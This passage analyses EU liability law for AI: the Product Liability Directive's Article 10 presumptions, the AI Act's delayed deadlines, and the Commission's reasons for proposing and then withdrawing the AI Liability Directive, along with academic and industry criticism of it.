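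### Article 10 of the revised Product Liability Directive

On the same day, the Commission proposed a rule much closer to this in the revised PLD. Under Article 10 of the final version, the claimant normally still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence, if the product fails to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The court presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect.

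The court must also presume a defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulties in proving it after disclosure, especially because the product is technically or scientifically complex. The court can presume both if the claimant shows that both are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

For the parents in the cleaning robot case, Article 10 of the PLD is better than Article 4 of the AILD, because they don't have to find out who was careless and it makes no difference whether the robot is high-risk. In its response to the proposals, *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot*, BEUC criticised the AILD for giving consumers less protection than the PLD. The rejected applicant cannot use Article 10, however, because the PLD does not cover discrimination.

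A simple rule was harder to write for the AILD than for product liability, where EU law already defines a defect and the damage that counts. The AILD had to fit 27 national systems of fault liability. This explains why it left fault and damage to national law, but not why Article 4 needed different rules for providers, professional users and private individuals.

### When the AI Act duties start

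Because the presumption was tied to the AI Act, it also depended on that law's timetable. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026 amending the AI Act, attributes the difficulty in applying the Act partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

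European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI embedded in regulated products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others are ready, it will be harder to say what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

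If the AILD were in force today, the applicant could not show that the provider had breached the listed duties, because those duties do not yet apply. She might be able to rely on national duties of care instead, since the closed list covered only providers "subject to" the Act's requirements, but a court would first have to accept that reading. The delay also affects the PLD, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. For almost a year after that, no claimant will be able to use a breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements to establish a presumption that a product was defective, although the other routes in Article 10 will be open.

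## Why the proposal kept fault-based liability and postponed strict liability

If the cleaning robot's operator had been strictly liable, the parents would have had to show only that the robot hit the stroller, not that anyone had been careless. The Commission considered strict liability for the operators of some AI systems, a question Staudenmayer had discussed at the January 2022 webinar, but postponed the decision until a review several years later.

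### What the directive left to national law

The AILD was a minimum harmonisation measure. Every member state would have had to add the disclosure rule and the presumption of causality to its law, but Article 1(4) would have let any state keep or adopt rules that helped claimants more. A country that already reversed the burden of proof, or made people strictly liable for dangerous activities, could have kept applying those rules in AI cases.

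The European Commission proposed no change to most of liability law. National law would still have defined fault and causation, decided which kinds of damage deserve compensation and how much, divided liability among several wrongdoers, and set the deadlines for suing. In the Commission's version of the cleaning robot accident, the baby's father sees the collision and suffers psychological trauma. With or without the directive, national law would have determined whether he could claim for that trauma.

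Full harmonisation would have given companies the same rules everywhere, but it would have forced some countries to reduce victims' existing protection. The Commission expected strong opposition from those governments. It also noted that the European Parliament, after debating the same question in 2020, had chosen minimum harmonisation in its own draft.

The European Commission admitted that this approach would not create an entirely level playing field. This was awkward because differences between national laws were one of its main reasons for proposing a directive.

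### The case for acting, and its figures

By default, the law of the country where the damage happens governs a claim. A company running the same robot in ten countries therefore has to understand ten sets of liability rules, and the Commission feared that new national laws on AI would make these rules diverge further. Small companies, which make up more than 95% of the companies in the EU's AI market, would suffer most because they rarely have their own lawyers. An estimated 19% of the smallest companies worked across borders, compared with 68% of large ones. Liability law may explain part of that gap, but language, money and staff may too, and the Commission did not separate these causes.

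Its other argument was about trust. In a behavioural study that the Commission ordered, people who thought victims of AI were unlikely to get compensation were less willing to use AI products. This was only a correlation, and the perceived risk of accidents also mattered. Better compensation might reassure people, but reducing accidents would probably reassure them more.

The forecast that the reform would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the AI market in 2025 started from estimates by the consultancy Deloitte of how much of the market in each sector was affected by unclear or differing liability rules. These ranged from about 20% in sectors such as real estate to about 40% in health and transport, based on how many companies saw liability as an obstacle and how much harm AI could do there. This gave an affected market of €10.2 billion to €21.3 billion in 2025. The Commission assumed that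 the reform would increase that affected market by 5%.

The forecast is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude, because the 5% figure behind it is weak. Deloitte had estimated a gain of about 5% in cross-border trade for six uses of AI, but the Commission applied the percentage to the whole affected market. Deloitte had also assumed that the EU would introduce strict liability for some products, which the Commission decided not to do yet. The Commission replied that most of the gain would come from clearer and more similar rules, and that easing the burden of proof would achieve this too. It may have done so, but to a lesser extent, since the directive would have let member states' rules continue to differ.

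In a narrower calculation for robot vacuum cleaners, the Joint Research Centre estimated that easier proof would bring total benefits of €30 million to €54 million for buyers, sellers and injured third parties. A single familiar product is easier to model, but robot vacuum cleaners were not the kind of AI that most worried the Commission.

### The three options

The Commission compared three options. The first only eased the burden of proof. The second also introduced strict liability for certain uses of AI, possibly with compulsory insurance. The third eased the burden of proof first and scheduled a review of whether to add strict liability and compulsory insurance.

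Strict liability under the second option would have covered only professional operators, because consumers usually have little control over how a highly autonomous system behaves. It would have applied to products and services listed in an annex that the Commission could update. The likely candidates were systems that can seriously harm people who never chose to be near them, such as autonomous vehicles and drones. A stationary robot in a closed factory would probably not have been listed. With compulsory insurance, victims could have claimed directly from the operator's insurer, which could have recovered the money from whoever caused the accident, such as the producer of a defective component.

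The Commission estimated the following effects:

| | Easier proof only | With strict liability | Staged approach, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra liability insurance premiums per year, EU-wide | €5.35–16.1 million | €8.89–26.82 million, or €12.44–37.57 million with compulsory insurance | €5.35–16.1 million |
| Average saving for a victim, per case | about €2,000 | about €2,500 | about €2,000 |
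| Extra litigation costs for a business defending a claim | €200–1,600 | €100–1,500 | €200–1,600 |
| Total score | 24 | 21 | 24 |

Most of these figures rest on assumptions. Legal experts had estimated that victims pay €4,149 more for technical expertise when AI is involved. The Commission assumed that easier proof would save them about half of this and strict liability about 60%. It then assumed that defendants would bear part of the cost instead. In these figures, strict liability costs defendants slightly less in court because nobody has to argue about fault, although they would lose more often.

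The Commission assumed that insurance premiums for AI risks would rise by 15%, 25% or 35%, depending on the option. The main text of the impact assessment puts these premiums at €10.57 million to €32.21 million. A 15% rise would add at most €4.8 million, so the totals in the table must come from a larger base not given there. The difference hardly matters for the decision, since even the highest estimate is under 0.1% of the about €42 billion Europeans pay each year for general liability insurance.

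The scores come from six criteria, each rated from −5 to +5. The option with strict liability lost one point each on legal certainty, coherence and proportionality. It got the same score as the others for preventing a lack of compensation, even though the Commission wrote that it might do this more effectively. A slightly higher score on that criterion would have narrowed an already small gap.

The option that only made proof easier tied for first place with the staged approach, because both would have introduced the same rules at first. But the proposal's explanatory memorandum states that the staged approach ranked highest. In the impact assessment, the European Commission described its choice between the two as political. With a review, it would acknowledge Parliament's request for strict liability and the wishes of most citizens and consumer groups without yet imposing anything on businesses.

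### The review in Article 5

Article 5 required the Commission to review the directive and report on it within five years of the deadline for member states to write it into national law. That deadline was two years after the directive entered into force, so victims might have waited seven years for the report and longer for any new law.

The report had to examine how well the disclosure rule and the presumption were working. It also had to assess whether operators of certain AI systems should be liable without fault and whether they needed insurance, considering the effect on the use of AI, especially by small companies. The European Commission could have attached a legislative proposal but did not have to.

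Member states would have sent the Commission data every year under a monitoring programme. The data could have covered court cases, settlements and the serious incidents that companies must report under the AI Act. This was a sensible plan given how little evidence there was, but settlements are often confidential, and the victims the Commission worried about most, those who give up before suing, do not appear in court records.

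### Reasons for waiting

The Commission postponed strict liability mainly because the AI systems most likely to justify it were not yet widely available. It thought it could not yet describe these systems precisely enough for companies to know whether strict liability would apply to them. A precise description mattered even more for compulsory insurance, because a company without cover could not have entered the market. Insurers also said they lacked accident data, which could make premiums high at first.

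Easing the burden of proof might also turn out to be enough. Strict liability would then have been a larger intervention in national law than necessary, and the Commission would have struggled to justify it as proportionate.

The European Commission cited the same lack of evidence as a reason to act early on the burden of proof and to wait on strict liability. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a rebuttable presumption does less damage than strict liability if the problem turns out to be small. But the Commission conceded that any gap left by easier proof would continue to affect victims while officials collected the data.

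In the public consultation, 77% of responding citizens wanted fully harmonised strict liability. The seven consumer organisations supported only minimum harmonisation, which would have preserved stronger national rules. Among businesses, 70% opposed strict liability with minimum harmonisation, but with full harmonisation only 42% opposed it and 30% supported it. Many companies evidently objected more to having 27 different strict liability regimes than to strict liability itself. Almost all the small companies that responded individually were in favour, though there were only about nine.

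National governments gave the Commission little guidance. Authorities from five member states took part in the consultation and disagreed with each other. The Commission then held a workshop for all member states, where most neither supported nor opposed the initiative.

### The charge that the proposal was too weak

Parliament had asked for much more in October 2020. In a resolution drafted by Axel Voss, it called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they could prove they were not at fault.

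Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, compares the Commission's package with this plan in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023) and calls the package "a half-hearted approach". He thinks the two proposed directives were steps in the right direction, but that disclosure and narrow presumptions would leave too many victims uncompensated. He would replace both directives with a single regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state.

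Hacker would limit strict liability to high-risk AI systems that should not cause harm at all, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. Other systems inevitably disadvantage some people even when they work properly. A credit scoring system, for example, has to give some applicants a bad score, so Hacker would apply only rebuttable presumptions of a defect and of causation. Recruitment software seems to belong in the same group, because an employer with one job and fifty applicants has to reject 49 of them, and it would make no sense to compensate them all. Even Hacker, one of the Commission's sharper critics, would therefore not apply strict liability to the rejected applicant's claim in the earlier example, but she would no longer have to prove the provider's fault first.

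Hacker also objects to borrowing the AI Act's risk categories because, he argues, they mix up risks to society with risks to individuals. The Commission itself mentioned autonomous drones as systems that can hurt people but fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which supports his argument.

The Commission's best answer to demands for strict liability was that victims of AI should be protected as well as other victims, but no better. If a careful driver hits a stroller with a cleaning machine in a country without strict liability for such machines, the parents get nothing from the driver or the driver's employer. If a robot did the same, they would get compensation under strict liability for AI. The Commission considered this difference hard to justify.

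Supporters of strict liability think equal treatment is the wrong aim. They argue that some accidents will happen even if everyone takes care, and that the company profiting from the machine should pay for them. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian professor of private law, took this position in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study that Parliament's legal affairs committee requested and published that July. Bertolini proposes making a single operator liable for each high-risk system, the one that controls it and benefits economically from it. The operator could then recover the money from others in the supply chain. Under this rule, the parents in the robot case would know whom to sue even before they knew what went wrong.

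Bertolini compares four options for the AILD: withdrawing it, keeping it unchanged, adding a clear fault-based rule for high-risk systems, and turning it into a strict liability law. He prefers strict liability, considers the fault-based rule an acceptable improvement, and ranks keeping the AILD unchanged below withdrawing it.

Bertolini gives two main reasons for this harsh verdict. The AILD offered claimants so little for so much effort that judges would fall back on familiar national rules, so the differences between countries would remain. It would also make a better law harder to pass later. If judges had ignored the directive, it would have been useless rather than harmful, so the verdict depends mostly on the second reason. The Commission could have pointed to Article 5, which scheduled a decision on exactly the rule Bertolini wants. But the EU took almost forty years to replace its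 first Product Liability Directive, so he has some grounds for doubting that a weak law would soon be replaced by a stronger one.

His own preference also raises a difficulty. The AI Act's high-risk category includes recruitment, where Hacker's distinction matters, so a strict liability law for all high-risk systems would have to define harm carefully to avoid making employers liable for ordinary rejections of job applicants.

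### The charge that it was unnecessary

Many companies thought the EU needed no directive. In the consultation, 32% of business respondents agreed that it was uncertain how national liability rules would apply to AI, and 52% disagreed. Most also disagreed that leaving the rules unadapted would reduce trust in AI or the use of it. The German Insurance Association said the voluntary insurance market was working well. Insurance Europe, the European industry association, said general liability policies already covered much of the material damage that AI might cause.

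The Commission suspected that businesses had answered as future defendants and forgotten that AI could harm them too. Their answers give this some support. More of them agreed than disagreed, by 41% to 28%, that victims would struggle to prove claims involving opaque and complex AI, and a majority accepted that victims would be less well protected as a result. Businesses seem to have objected more to paying for the solution than to the Commission's description of the problem.

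The European Commission wrote that companies' interest in keeping gaps in compensation should not determine public policy. Yet it cited the opposition of 63% of business respondents as one reason for rejecting a full reversal of the burden of proof. It evidently gave their views considerable weight when deciding how far the proposal should go.

The insurers' argument counts against compulsory insurance, but it does little to show that victims can already win their claims. A liability insurer generally pays when its customer is liable, so if the victim cannot prove fault, the insurer has no reason to pay, however good the policy is.

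The lack of court cases and the adoption of the revised Product Liability Directive in 2024 were better arguments against the AI Liability Directive. In May 2025, Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee, which was in charge of it, to recommend rejecting it.

### The withdrawal

Parliament had suspended work on the AILD until the EU adopted the AI Act. When work resumed in 2024, the legal affairs committee ordered another study, this time from Parliament's research service. The study, published in September, recommended covering general-purpose AI and other software, and replacing the AI-specific directive with a regulation on software liability. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* described this as a call to broaden the law. Committee members disagreed in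 December about whether the EU needed to harmonise these rules at all, and the committee held a hearing on 30 January 2025.

The following month, the European Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Poland, which chaired the meetings of national governments at the time, had been interested in continuing. Many MEPs criticised the decision, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*.

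Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that a directive would not produce uniform rules because each member state would implement it differently. That was true of this directive, and the Commission had accepted it in 2022 when it chose minimum harmonisation. But some directives leave member states less freedom. As Hacker notes, the Commission's proposal for the revised PLD was also a directive, and it aimed at full harmonisation. Virkkunen's argument supports a stricter directive or a regulation better than it supports having no common rules on fault claims.

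Voss, who was responsible for steering the AILD through Parliament, defended it on similar grounds, warning that without it companies would face 27 different national systems. The AILD would have left many of those differences in place, but it would have set common minimum rules on disclosure and causation. He still planned to publish a draft report in June 2025, with a vote by the full Parliament in February 2026.

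The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. This also cancelled the review in Article 5, so the Commission no longer had a deadline for deciding whether operators of dangerous AI systems should be strictly liable.
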